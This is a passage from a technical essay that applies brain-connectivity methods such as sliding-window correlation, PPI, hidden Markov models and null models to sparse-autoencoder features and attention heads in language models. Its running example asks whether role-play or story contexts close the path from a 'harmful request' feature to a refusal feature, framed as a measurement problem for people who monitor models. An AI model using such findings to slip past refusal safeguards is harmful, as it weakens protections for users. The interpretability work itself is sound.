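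Biological neurons also have a threshold, and a well-known paper by de la Rocha, Doiron and colleagues describes the same effect in its title, *Correlation between neural spike trains increases with firing rate*. Schulz, Sahani and Carandini (2015) looked for the effect in 22,705 pairs of neurons in anaesthetised cats, in *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex*. The average noise correlation was only 0.03, but it grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the pair's joint firing rate. The mathematical cap did not cause this growth, since the measured correlations were much closer to zero than to the bounds.

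Schulz and colleagues attributed the higher correlations during flashing stripes to this effect, since these stimuli evoked higher firing rates. But the effect did not explain why natural films produced correlations about three times as high as drifting stripes did, even among pairs with similarly high firing rates. In most of their later comparisons, they therefore divided each correlation by the value expected from the pair's firing rates alone. The effect does not always go in the same direction. *When do correlations increase with firing rates in recurrent networks?* reports that the sensitivity of correlations to shared inhibitory input can rise or fall with firing rate.

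### A shared source

Two features can also vary together because a third one, K, drives both. In the simplest version,

$$A = aK + e_A, \qquad B = bK + e_B, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}_c(A,B) = ab\,\mathrm{Var}_c(K)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fixed weights and the remainders $e_A$ and $e_B$ are unrelated to K and to each other. The weights stay the same in every context, but the variance of K need not. If $a$, $b$ and the variances of both remainders are all 1, the correlation between A and B is 0.5 when K has a variance of 1, and 0.2 when K has a variance of 0.25. If K is constant, the correlation is zero.

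A feature that represents role-play might be active at the same high level on every role-play token. Because it wouldn't vary within role-play, it would contribute nothing to the correlations there, even if it raised the averages of hundreds of other features. In a sample that mixes role-play with plain questions, the same feature would vary a great deal and make those other features look related.

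Shared sources matter especially for maps of a single layer. *When do correlations increase with firing rates in recurrent networks?* notes that if there is no path between two cells, any correlation between their outputs must come from correlated inputs. The same applies to two SAE features at the same layer and token, because both are computed from the same residual-stream vector and neither feeds into the other. A feature can influence features in later layers, at its own token or later ones, but it can affect its own layer only through the text the model writes next. So the links in a map like that of Li and colleagues, who used one layer of Gemma, must reflect causes further upstream or the workings of the SAE rather than direct connections between the linked features.

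The source can be a signal with no meaning of its own. Pernice and Azeredo da Silveira (2018), in *Interpretation of correlated neural variability from models of feed-forward and recurrent circuits*, also considered a fluctuating gain, a single signal that multiplies the activity of all neurons. The covariance of each pair is then proportional to the product of the two firing rates. A stimulus that changes the rates therefore changes the whole covariance matrix, even though the gain signal fluctuates as before.

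### Gating

Most researchers hope to find gating, in which the context changes how strongly B responds to A. This can happen in a fixed network because the network is nonlinear.

A threshold can change the correlation between two features, A and B. Suppose $B = \max(0,\ wA + g_c)$, where $w$ is a fixed weight and $g_c$ depends on the context. As long as the sum is positive, B rises by $w$ for every unit of A. If the context makes $g_c$ so negative that the sum stays below zero, B doesn't respond to A. Take $w = 1$ and let A range from 0 to 1. B equals A when $g_c = 0$ and is always zero when $g_c = -1$.

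Attention provides another way. An attention head adds to position $t$ a weighted sum of what it reads at earlier positions $s$:

$$\mathrm{out}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, V x_s$$

The matrix $V$ is fixed, but the model computes the attention weights $\alpha_{ts}$ separately for each text. For example, the refusal feature appears at a later token than the harm feature, so attention has to carry the harm signal forward from the user's instruction. If a story draws the head's attention to a character's description, $\alpha_{ts}$ for the instruction becomes small and little of the harm signal reaches the later token.

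Both cases fit one formula. Let $y = F(x, c)$ be the activity of some later features as a function of earlier features $x$ and the context $c$, where $F$ is the same in every context. Near the typical activity in context $c$, a small change in $x$ changes $y$ by approximately $J_c$ times that change, where $J_c$ is the matrix of slopes $\partial F/\partial x$. It follows that

$$\Sigma_y^{(c)} \approx J_c\, \Sigma_x^{(c)}\, J_c^{\top}$$

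where $\Sigma_x^{(c)}$ and $\Sigma_y^{(c)}$ are the covariance matrices of the earlier and later features. In a linear network $J$ would be the same everywhere, and only the input covariance could change. In a transformer both can. The formula is an approximation for small variations around one typical state. If the gate is open for some stories and closed for others, $J$ varies within the context, and the result is again a mixture.

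Gating matters because it would change what the model does with a feature. If stories merely contain fewer harmful requests, the model may still refuse each one it gets. But if a story context closes the path from the "harmful request" feature H to the refusal feature R, the model may recognise a harmful request and still comply. Anyone who monitors or steers a model would want to know which is happening.

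A correlation matrix can't tell them. Suppose that $R = sH + e$, where $s$ is the slope and $e$ stands for all other influences on R, unrelated to H. Very different changes can lead to the same correlation:

| Situation | Variance of H | Slope $s$ | Variance of $e$ | Correlation of H and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Stories: the gate nearly closes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
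| Stories: H hardly varies | 0.015 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Stories: other influences on R grow | 1 | 0.8 | 23 | 0.16 |

Only the nearly closed gate changes how R responds to H. In this small example, the covariances would help identify that change, because the covariance of H and R divided by the variance of H gives the slope, provided nothing else drives both features. In general, even the full covariance matrix is not enough to determine the slopes. For any invertible slope matrix $J$, the input covariance $J^{-1}\Sigma_y (J^{-1})^{\top}$ produces the same output covariance $\Sigma_y$, so infinitely many combinations of slopes and inputs are consistent with the output.

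The same ambiguity exists in brains. *Balanced Synaptic Input Shapes the Correlation between Neural Spike Trains* treats the correlation between two neurons' outputs as the correlation between their inputs multiplied by a "correlation susceptibility", and notes that a change in the output correlation may come from either factor. In *Investigating the Correlation–Firing Rate Relationship in Heterogeneous Recurrent Networks*, the factor corresponding to the susceptibility contains the slopes of the two neurons' firing rates with respect to their input, which resemble the entries of $J$.

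Measurements under many conditions can narrow down the possible causes of a change in correlation. Pernice and Azeredo da Silveira compared their models with recordings from the auditory cortex of mice that heard 65 sounds 15 times each. If a shared gain causes the correlations, the main direction of the variability should follow the average response from sound to sound. If shared inputs or dense recurrent connections cause them, it may stay close to the direction in which all neurons rise and fall equally. The recordings were consistent with a recurrent network with random effective connections. Comparing only two contexts does not reveal such a pattern, so the more direct approach is to change H by a known amount in each context and measure the effect on R.

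### Errors that come from the dictionary

So far A and B have been features of the model itself. In practice they are units of an SAE, and the SAE's errors depend on which features occur together. These errors can differ between contexts, as can errors that arise because the SAE treats tokens as independent.

Feature splitting is the mildest problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for units that respond to a token's first letter in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, "starts with L" had split into a unit for lower-case l and another for capital L. A feature that correlates with the letter regardless of case would correlate mostly with the lower-case unit in ordinary prose and with the capital unit in a text written in capitals. Between the two texts, one correlation would seem to disappear and another to appear.

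Absorption is harder to notice. In another of these SAEs, a unit appeared to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on the word "short". A unit for "short" fired instead, and Chanin and colleagues found by ablation that this unit supplied the information about the first letter. The "starts with S" component of its direction was about a fifth as large as the main unit's, but it fired about five times as strongly. This arrangement lowers the SAE's sparsity penalty, because representing "short" then takes one active unit instead of two. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

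They also trained an SAE on a toy model with a parent and a child feature, like the one in the previous section. The parent was active in 25% of cases and the child in 5%. These rates imply a phi of 0.40 between the true features, but absorption makes the phi between the SAE's units −0.11.

Absorption could easily be mistaken for gating. Suppose H and R are always active on the same 25% of requests, and the SAE also has an explosives unit that absorbs H, so the H unit doesn't fire on requests about explosives. In a sample with no such requests, phi between the H unit and the R unit is 1. If stories contain the same share of harmful requests, but four fifths of these are about explosives, the H unit fires on only 5% of requests and phi drops to 0.40. The researcher might conclude that stories weaken the link between harm and refusal, when only the topic has changed.

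Using a narrower dictionary to avoid absorption makes another error worse. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few units merges features that are correlated in its training data. They trained an SAE with a single unit on two features. When the features were independent, the unit learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the unit's direction also included a component of the second, about a quarter as large as its component of the first. When the features were negatively correlated, the unit included a negative component of the second. This happens because reconstruction error is smaller when one unit represents both features imperfectly than when it represents one well and ignores the other.

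To look for merging in real sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers added 64 units to a trained SAE, trained it further, and checked whether the old units' directions had changed along the directions of the new ones. They tested SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 units. The effect was much stronger in those with 4,096 units or fewer, but all of them showed some of it.

Merging carries correlations from the training data into every later context. It can also create a shared source where the model has none. Suppose two units track unrelated features, but each also includes a third feature, with a weight of 0.25, that has no unit of its own. If all three features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two units is 0.06. It rises to 0.20 in a context where the third feature's standard deviation doubles. Partial correlation can't remove this effect because the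 third feature isn't in the table.

A similar error can occur in recordings of neurons when background spikes from many cells are attributed to a single neuron. Schulz and colleagues tested this by replacing a growing share of the spikes of well-isolated neurons with background spikes, while keeping firing rates constant. Noise correlations rose by a factor of up to 1.75. Isolation quality was the most important of the eleven factors they examined.

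An SAE may also split one concept into a group of related units. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts such as temperature, colour and the day of the week, which language models represent along curves or curved surfaces. An SAE can capture such a concept compactly, with a few positively correlated units that are all active for every value. It can also tile the curve with many units that each respond to a small range of values, which makes them negatively correlated. The sign of the correlation can therefore depend on the dictionary even when the model's representation is the same. In tests with artificial data, the SAE came closest to the compact solution with about four active units per input, and did worse with fewer or more. The SAEs for real language models mixed the two solutions.

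Bhalla and colleagues recovered many of these groups afterwards from the units' co-activation. They fitted an Ising model, a model from physics, to estimate the direct coupling between each pair of on–off units while accounting for the other units. Strong couplings, positive or negative, marked units that belonged to the same concept. The method is less reliable when single units respond to several unrelated concepts, as many units in real SAEs do.

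## How neuroscience measures changing connectivity in the brain

Since about 2010, many neuroscientists have studied whether the correlations between brain regions change from minute to minute. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen levels throughout the brain. More oxygen-rich blood flows to a region when its neurons become active, so the signal there rises a few seconds later and takes several more seconds to fade. The scanner records the whole brain every second or two. Researchers usually average the signal within each of a few hundred regions, which gives one series of numbers per region, much as an SAE gives one series of strengths per feature.

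Functional connectivity is the statistical dependence between the activity of two brain regions over time, usually measured by Pearson correlation. Structural connectivity consists of the nerve fibres through which one region can influence another. These fibres hardly change during a scan, just as a language model's weights stay fixed in use. Studies of "static" functional connectivity compute one correlation matrix for the whole scan, while studies of time-varying functional connectivity let the matrix change within the scan. The person being scanned may perform tasks or lie still without a task, which is called the resting state.

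### Windows, states and interaction terms

Sliding-window correlation is by far the most common method. *Cerebral functional connectivity periodically (de)synchronizes with anatomical constraints* (Liégeois, Ziegler and colleagues, 2014) applied it to 14 volunteers at rest, dividing each brain into 1,015 regions. Each session had 297 usable images, taken two seconds apart. With a window of 20 images, the method correlates the regions' activity over images 1 to 20, then 2 to 21, and so on, which gives 278 matrices instead of one. The researchers compared each matrix with a map of the same person's nerve fibres. In one participant, with a 26-second window, the resemblance ranged from 24% to 76% of its value for the whole session. When the resemblance was high, the regions formed more clearly separate groups.

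Hundreds of matrices are hard to interpret, so researchers usually look next for a few recurring patterns, called connectivity states. *Neurocognitive characterization of behaviour and mental illness through time-varying brain network analysis*, a recent example, used scans of 1,417 nineteen-year-olds at rest and during three tasks. It used signals from 61 brain components, so each window gives a list of 1,830 correlations. The k-means algorithm then places *k* centres among these lists, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its lists, and repeats until the assignments settle. From the results, researchers can calculate how long a brain stays in each state and how often it moves to another. However, k-means returns *k* groups even if the data contain no distinct states.

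A hidden Markov model can find states without windows. It assumes that the brain is in one of a small number of unobserved states at each time $t$:

$$P(s_t = m \mid s_{t-1} = \ell) = \pi_{\ell m}, \qquad x_t \mid s_t = m \ \sim\ N(\mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state and $x_t$ lists the activity of all regions. The probability of moving from state $\ell$ to state $m$ is $\pi_{\ell m}$, and each state has its own average activity $\mu_m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_m$. Fitting the model means estimating these parameters and the most likely state at each time. If a state has a 95% chance of continuing from one image to the next, it lasts for 20 images on average. Two states can differ only in their averages, and a switch between them then changes average activity but not connectivity.

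With 333 regions, each covariance matrix has more than 55,000 separate entries, too many to estimate well from one short scan. *Detecting Dynamic Community Structure in Functional Brain Networks Across Individuals* (Ting, Samdin and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number by first sorting the regions into communities. It then fitted a hidden Markov model to the probabilities of links within and between communities, estimated from time-varying networks. In scans of people doing language and movement tasks, the model detected changes in these links as the task demands changed, without any information about when the tasks began or ended.

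If the researcher controls the task, there is no need to infer the state. Psychophysiological interaction (PPI) is a regression that predicts the activity of one region, B, from another, A:

$$y_B(t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, x_A(t) + \beta_2\, P(t) + \beta_3\, x_A(t)\,P(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

The variable $P(t)$ is 1 during the task and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is meant to account for the average change in B during the task. B rises by $\beta_1$ for every unit of A outside the task and by $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ during it, so the region × task coefficient $\beta_3$ measures how much the task changes the relation between A and B. In practice, researchers adjust $P(t)$ for the delay of the blood response.

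PPI compares slopes, which can stay the same when a correlation changes. In the previous section's example, the harm feature H hardly varies in stories. If we predict the refusal feature R from H, the slope is 0.80 in both contexts, so $\beta_3$ is zero. If we predict H from R, the slope falls from 0.80 to 0.03 in stories. PPI's result therefore depends on the direction we choose, and the regression can't show which direction is right.

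*Hippocampal connectivity with sensorimotor cortex during volitional finger movements* shows how a PPI prediction differs from an ordinary activation prediction. In one participant, the response expected from task timing was identical in all six task cycles, while the response predicted from hippocampal activity varied from cycle to cycle. *Toward Task Connectomics* (2019) applied PPI to pairs of regions across the whole brain and found that connectivity between two regions sometimes fell even when a task activated both.

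### The length of the window

A shorter window can follow faster changes, but it contains less data. Lurie, Kessler and colleagues (2020), in *Questions and controversies in the study of time-varying functional connectivity*, emphasise that any method for estimating time-varying connectivity will produce estimates that vary, even if the true correlation is constant. Overlapping windows also make random variation look smooth. If each 20-image window shares 19 images with the next, a correlation that is high by chance rises and falls gradually, much as a real change would.

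In *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity*, Laumann, Snyder and Gratton (2024) tested how much data it takes to tell correlations apart. They simulated pairs of signals with a fixed correlation and the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations as real scans. With less than two minutes of data, they couldn't reliably tell a true correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.7. Telling 0.1 from 0.3 took about 50 minutes. By the usual formula, telling 0.1 from 0.3 requires about 350 independent measurements, so the fMRI signal provides roughly one every nine seconds. A 60-second window therefore contains only about seven. If the true correlation is zero, estimates from such windows will have a standard deviation of about 0.4.

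Most studies use windows of 30 to 120 seconds. The recommendations within this range differ mainly because researchers have optimised for different things:

- One group of studies reviewed by Lurie and colleagues recommends at least about 60 seconds. If a window is shorter than one cycle of the slowest fluctuation in the signal, it contains only part of the cycle, and the correlation can swing up and down depending on which part. A related rule is to filter out any fluctuation that takes longer than the window.
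- Liégeois and colleagues tried windows from 4 to 200 seconds and looked for the length at which real data differed most from artificial data with constant connectivity. The difference was most significant at 40–60 seconds.
- Later studies reviewed by Lurie and colleagues suggest that windows shorter than 60 seconds may work better, for example when the aim is to predict people's characteristics.

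Even with a good window length, a short scan gives unreliable sliding-window measures. Laumann and colleagues estimate that reliable measures need at least ten minutes of data per person, and often more. In the 204 articles they surveyed from 2022 and the first half of 2023, the median amount of data was eight minutes, and 79% of the studies used some form of sliding window.

### The dispute over resting scans

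Researchers disagree about whether resting connectivity changes by more than chance, what causes any changes, and whether they are related to thinking. The answers depend first on the null model, the artificial data that show what chance alone produces. A common choice is phase randomisation, which splits each region's signal into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount that is the same for every region, and adds the waves back together. The new signals have the same spectrum (the mix of slow and fast fluctuations) and the same overall correlations as the real ones, but they come from a stationary process, whose statistical properties do not change over time.

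Liégeois and colleagues found larger swings in the real data than in such artificial data, but a team led by Timothy Laumann came to the opposite conclusion in 2017. According to Lurie and colleagues, Laumann's team measured multivariate kurtosis, which reflects how often the regions jointly take extreme values, and found values too low to rule out a stationary process. Laumann's team took this as evidence against time-varying connectivity at rest.

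Critics replied that a stationary process can have time-varying connectivity. In a hidden Markov model with fixed transition probabilities, for example, each state is as likely at one time as at any other before the data are seen, so the expected correlation is constant. In any actual run, though, the correlation switches whenever the state does. Other researchers found that high kurtosis sometimes fits a stationary process better than a non-stationary one. These criticisms seem statistically right to me, but they show only that the 2017 test was inconclusive, not that connectivity changes.

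Both sides have published new work since the 2020 review. Laumann and colleagues still hold that sampling error largely accounts for the apparent changes, and they cite several studies in which measures of resting dynamics differed little from null models. *System identification and surrogate data analyses imply approximate Gaussianity and non-stationarity* (Matsui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of real change in 412 scans of 103 people. The researchers wanted to know why two existing techniques could tell these scans from phase-randomised data. They fitted a model that predicts each image from the previous ten, and examined the residuals, the part of the signal that the model fails to predict. In 382 of the 412 scans, the residuals did not differ significantly from a bell curve, so unusual extreme values couldn't be the main reason the techniques could tell the data apart.

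They then cut the residuals into blocks, shuffled the blocks and rebuilt the signals. With blocks longer than 72 seconds, neither technique could distinguish the rebuilt signals from the real ones. Matsui and colleagues concluded that resting activity is non-stationary, with a characteristic timescale of about 70 seconds. The informative result is that shorter blocks failed the test, since very long blocks leave the data almost intact and would pass anyway. The test also doesn't isolate connectivity, because shuffling short blocks destroys slow changes in the strength of the signals as well as changes in their correlations. The researchers went on to study the strength of the residuals.

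That strength rose and fell with heart rate, breathing and, most closely, head movement. The links with heart rate and breathing remained after the researchers accounted for head movement, and they attribute the changes to arousal (how alert or drowsy a person is). Laumann and colleagues also accept that arousal alters connectivity, so the two sides agree more about causes than about statistics. They note that a third of supposedly awake participants enter light sleep within three minutes if their eyes are closed. Only 8% of the studies they surveyed monitored arousal.

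Some of the change seems to come from neurons. Lurie and colleagues describe simultaneous fMRI and electrical recordings in rats, in which the fMRI correlation between the left and right touch areas followed changes in the correlation of their electrical activity. They also warn against treating arousal as mere noise, because attention depends on it and removing its effects may remove part of what researchers want to study.

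The evidence linking changes in connectivity to thought is weaker. Time-varying connectivity can predict which of several tasks a person is doing, and it has correlated with people's reports of mind-wandering. When several people watch the same film or hear the same story, their connectivity changes at the same moments, which match events in the plot. But connectivity still varies under general anaesthesia. Sedated animals switch between connectivity states and stay in each for about as long as awake animals do, although awake monkeys show more states.

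Laumann and colleagues add that several studies linking resting scans to thoughts used maps of activity, not connectivity. Others compared people with one another, so the results may reflect lasting differences between people instead of passing thoughts. Thoughts also change within fractions of a second, while a usable estimate of connectivity takes minutes. In the 2023 editorial *Advancing the measurement, interpretation, and validation of dynamic functional connectivity*, O'Connor, Chang and Mitsis wrote that there was still much debate over whether short-timescale estimates relate reliably to behaviour and other traits. The evidence is stronger when researchers know what the person is seeing or doing than when they have to infer it from the scan.

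### How much tasks change brain networks

Even a deliberate change of task changes the overall correlation matrix only modestly. Lurie and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.9 between static networks at rest and during tasks, and of 0.5 to 0.9 between different tasks. Laumann and colleagues cite a 2014 study led by Michael Cole, which found that a stable core accounted for more than 80% of the variance in group-average connectivity across rest and tasks.

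Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, separated the effects of person, task and day. They used data from nine people who each had ten scanning sessions, with a period of rest and four tasks in every session. The tasks involved judging visual patterns, word meaning, memory and movement. The researchers computed correlations among 333 regions for each person and task, pooling five sessions at a time to reduce sampling error. They then correlated every pair of the resulting matrices. They reported average similarity on Fisher's *z* scale, which the last column below converts back to an ordinary correlation:

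| Matrices compared | Similarity (*z*) | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, tasks and sessions | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Different people, same task | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Same person, different task or sessions | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| Same person, same sessions | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Same person, same task | 1.34 | 0.87 |

Two people's networks are only slightly more similar when they do the same task than when they do different tasks. Within one person, the correlation between networks rises from about 0.79 when the tasks differ to 0.87 when they match. Tasks do change connectivity, but largely in a different way for each person, so averaging over people hides most of the effect. Comparing a single language model across two contexts is more like the comparison within one person.

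A high overall similarity can also hide large changes in a few places. There are 55,278 pairs among 333 regions, so a task could greatly change several hundred of them with little effect on the correlation between whole matrices. In Gratton and colleagues' data, the task effects shared across people were strongest in early visual and movement areas. *Large-scale intrinsic connectivity is consistent across varying task demands* likewise reports that most differences between tasks were local. Some areas that a task activated became more connected to their network, while areas that it deactivated became less connected to the active network. When connectivity and activity change in the same places, the change in activity may have produced the change in correlation.

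### Correlations inflated by a shared response

*Task activations produce spurious but systematic inflation of task functional connectivity estimates* (Cole, Ito et al., 2019) starts with two random signals that have a correlation of −0.10. Raising both signals by the same amount during two blocks of "task" time increases their correlation over the whole recording to 0.79, even though neither signal influences the other. This is the mixing problem from the previous section, with task and rest as the two kinds of data. Calculating the correlation from only the task periods removes the problem and gives −0.07.

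That remedy failed when Cole and colleagues simulated the slow blood response. Both signals rose gradually together at the start of each block, which produced a correlation of 0.95 within the task periods. The researchers then averaged each signal's response over the two blocks and subtracted this average from each block, which reduced the correlation to −0.04.

They repeated the test in a more realistic simulation of 300 brain regions in 24 artificial participants. A hundred of the regions had no connections to the other 200. The researchers stimulated 25 regions in the isolated group and 25 in another group at the same time, then looked for pairs across the gap whose correlation was significantly higher during the task than at rest. Any such pair is a false positive, and chance should produce about 1% of them at the threshold they used:

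| Simulated data | False positives |
|---|---|
| Before adding the blood response | 2% |
| With the blood response, no correction | about 40% |
| After removing an average response of standard shape | 20% |
| After removing an average response of the wrong shape | 25% |

The standard correction assumes that every region's blood response has the same shape. In fact the shape differs between regions and people, so part of the average response remains after the correction and still produces false correlations. More flexible methods assume no shape and instead estimate a separate average for each moment after the start of a task. Cole and colleagues found that these methods corrected the inflated correlations without weakening real effects.

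Real scans showed the same inflation with both PPI and ordinary correlation. The task term $\beta_2 P(t)$ in the PPI equation is meant to remove the average response, but does so only if $P(t)$ has the right shape. For this reason, *The Brain's Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior* avoids standard PPI. It estimates the average response flexibly, at about five time points per trial in its word-meaning tasks, and correlates what is left after subtracting it.

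Subtracting the average response could reverse a conclusion. Ito, Brincat and colleagues (2020) found in *Task-evoked activity quenches neural correlations and variability across cortical areas* that activity evoked by a task reduces correlations between areas. If a shared response raises the measured correlation by more than the task lowers the real one, uncorrected data will show an increase. The correlation that remains after subtraction, called the noise correlation, may still have a shared source, such as how much attention the person pays on each trial.

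### From brains to language models

Null models apply directly to language models, because a language model's features also fluctuate along a text and short samples will produce apparent changes by chance. But the artificial data need to suit the features. Phase randomisation would turn an SAE feature that is zero on most tokens into one that is rarely zero, so shuffling whole blocks of text is a more natural starting point. It also helps to use several null models that preserve progressively more properties of the data. *Arousal state alters brain network switching and moderates cognitive task performance* uses four. The first keeps only the averages of the signals, the second also keeps their variances, the third adds each region's correlation with the whole-brain signal, and the fourth adds the overall correlations between three networks. If an effect disappears when a property is added,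 that property could explain the effect.

Removing average responses is useful too. If every role-play prompt opens with a description of a character, two unrelated features that are both strong there and weak afterwards will correlate within role-play because they follow the same average course. When the prompts have the same layout, it helps to subtract each feature's average at each position across many prompts, which is equivalent to the flexible correction in fMRI. Subtracting only each feature's overall average does not help, because the shared rise and fall remains.

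Many of the difficulties with brain scans don't arise in a language model. No slow blood response separates a feature from its measurement, and no head movement, breathing or drowsiness can be mistaken for a change in connectivity. The recommended window lengths therefore don't translate into a number of tokens. A researcher also knows the entire input, can label each context in advance, and can run the same text again with one sentence changed. Inferring hidden states may still help find unexpected shifts within a long conversation, but comparing plain questions with role-play doesn't require it. A researcher with too few role-play prompts can write or generate more, whereas a participant has to come back for another session if eight minutes of scanning is too little.

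## Brain-network methods applied to language models

Since 2025, a few groups have applied standard brain-imaging tools to language models. Most compute one map for a whole collection of text, much as studies of static functional connectivity do, which averages out any differences between contexts. Other researchers track a model's activations through a text as the context grows token by token.

### Attention heads as brain regions

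*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats each attention head as a brain region and builds two maps of the connections between heads.

The structural map uses only the weights. Each head has a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$, which determines how it chooses the earlier positions it attends to, and another, $W_{OV}$, which determines what it copies from them. An earlier head A can influence a later head B by changing what B looks for (its queries), what B finds at each position (its keys) or what B copies (its values). The strength of the query path is

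$$SC_Q(A \to B) = \lVert W_{OV}^{A}\, W_{QK}^{B} \rVert_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is large if A writes strongly in directions that B's queries read. Similar formulas cover keys and values, and the total is the sum of the three. These numbers are the same in every context.

Li and colleagues build the functional map by running text through the model. At each token $t$, head $i$ adds a vector $o_i(t)$ to the residual stream, and they use the length of this vector, $x_i(t) = \lVert o_i(t) \rVert_2$, as the head's activity. They then correlate these lengths across tokens for every pair of heads. Because length leaves out a vector's direction, the map would not change if a head added quite different vectors in role-play but with the same lengths on the same tokens.

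Heads in the same layer read the same residual-stream vector. To reduce the influence of this shared input, the researchers regressed each head's activity on the vector's length and correlated what was left. This amounts to a partial correlation with one control variable, similar to removing the whole brain's average signal in fMRI research. But one number per token can't capture everything that heads read from a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Heads in the same layer remained strongly correlated after the correction.

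The Louvain algorithm then sorts the heads into communities. It treats each positive correlation as a link, ignores the negative ones, and looks for the grouping with the highest modularity. Written as a sum over communities $c$, this is

$$Q(\gamma) = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{K} - \gamma\left(\frac{K_c}{K}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $K_c$ is the sum of the link strengths of all heads in community $c$, $L_c$ is the part of $K_c$ that comes from links to other heads in the same community, and $K$ is the sum of $K_c$ over all communities. A grouping scores well if the links inside its communities are stronger than expected from the heads' overall link strengths. A higher $\gamma$ favours more and smaller communities. Li and colleagues tried 16 values from 0.5 to 2 and kept the grouping with the highest $Q$. But for any given grouping, $Q$ falls as $\gamma$ rises, so this rule should almost always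 select 0.5, which favours a few large communities.

The first of four null models randomises the phases of each head's signal separately. This destroys the correlations between heads, whereas the identical shifts used for resting brain scans preserve them, so the model tests only whether the heads are related at all. The second rewires the links between heads, the third shuffles the heads within each layer of the structural map, and the fourth shuffles the labels of a known circuit.

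### What the head map recovers

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and within each layer they form groups of four that share their key and value matrices. Li and colleagues predicted that heads in the same group would behave more alike, then ran about 49,000 tokens from The Pile through the model. After the correction, the average size of the correlation was 0.360 for heads in the same group and 0.176 for heads in the same layer but different groups. None of 10,000 shuffles produced a difference that large. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads fell into the same community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling. The shuffled figure is high, as expected with a few large communities.

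This test is fairly easy to pass, because two heads that share a value matrix and attend to the same token start from the same vector. Still, it shows that the network's fixed connections affect the correlations, and this effect should persist across contexts.

Apart from these groups, the structural map is only weakly related to the functional one. Across pairs of heads in Llama, the correlation between the two maps falls from 0.17 in the first third of the layers to 0.01 in the last. In Pythia-160M it falls from 0.40 to −0.07, and in GPT-2 Small it is 0.20 in both the middle and the last third. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variance. The input could therefore shape much of the functional correlations, but these results don't prove that it does, because the structural measure omits the MLP layers and includes pathways that the model may never use.

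The second test concerns a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had used interventions to find 26 heads with seven roles in this circuit. Li and colleagues checked whether heads with the same role fell into the same community when the model read 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. The results for the corrected correlations were:

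| Score | Trained model | Random weights | Trained model, roles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | 0.37 | 0.05 | about 0.17 |
| Share of heads in their role's main community | 0.81 | 0.70 | about 0.66 |

The comparison with random weights shows that training matters. Shuffled roles are a better baseline for judging the match, because with only 26 heads and seven roles, even a chance match has mutual information well above zero. A score of 0.37, against 0.17 for shuffled roles, is a partial recovery. Some of it may reflect depth, since heads with the same role in this circuit are mostly in the same or neighbouring layers, and shuffling the roles among all 26 heads removes that pattern too.

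Li and colleagues run GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of layers and heads, on the same fixed text. The resulting maps of correlations between heads differ considerably, so they depend on what a model has learned and not just on its architecture. None of the experiments varies the context for a single model. The researchers compare their mixed corpus to a resting-state scan, but because the corpus combines code, chat and scientific papers, the maps will also link heads that merely respond to the same kind of text. The structural map would be identical for plain questions and role-play. Making a separate correlation map for each would take little compute, since the whole analysis of Llama takes about 15 minutes on one GPU.

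### Networks of neurons

Independent component analysis (ICA) is another common tool in brain imaging. It treats each recorded signal as a mixture of a few hidden source signals:

$$x_i(t) = \sum_k a_{ik}\, s_k(t)$$

The algorithm chooses the sources $s_k$ to be as statistically independent as possible. The neurons with the largest weights $a_{ik}$ for source $k$ form network $k$. Unlike a head in the Louvain method, a neuron can belong to several networks.

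Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied ICA to the outputs of the MLP layers in three models. They extracted ten template networks from one set of texts, ran ICA separately on other texts, and counted how often similar networks appeared. The table gives some of their counts. One text can supply several matching networks, so a count can exceed the number of texts.

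| Model and template | News | Wikipedia | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no. 1 | 15 | 208 | 142 | 140 |
| GPT-2, no. 9 | 15 | 0 | 51 | 112 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no. 7 | 64 | 73 | 55 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no. 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no. 10 | 64 | 70 | 55 | 2 |

In GPT-2, most templates recurred often in all four kinds of text. In Qwen2.5-3B, only template 7 did, and four of the ten hardly appeared. The largest model, ChatGLM3-6B, produced 19 matches across all templates and texts. The criterion for a match is also loose. Two networks match if the neurons they share make up more than a fifth of all the distinct neurons in the two combined, so networks of equal size need to share only about a third of their neurons.

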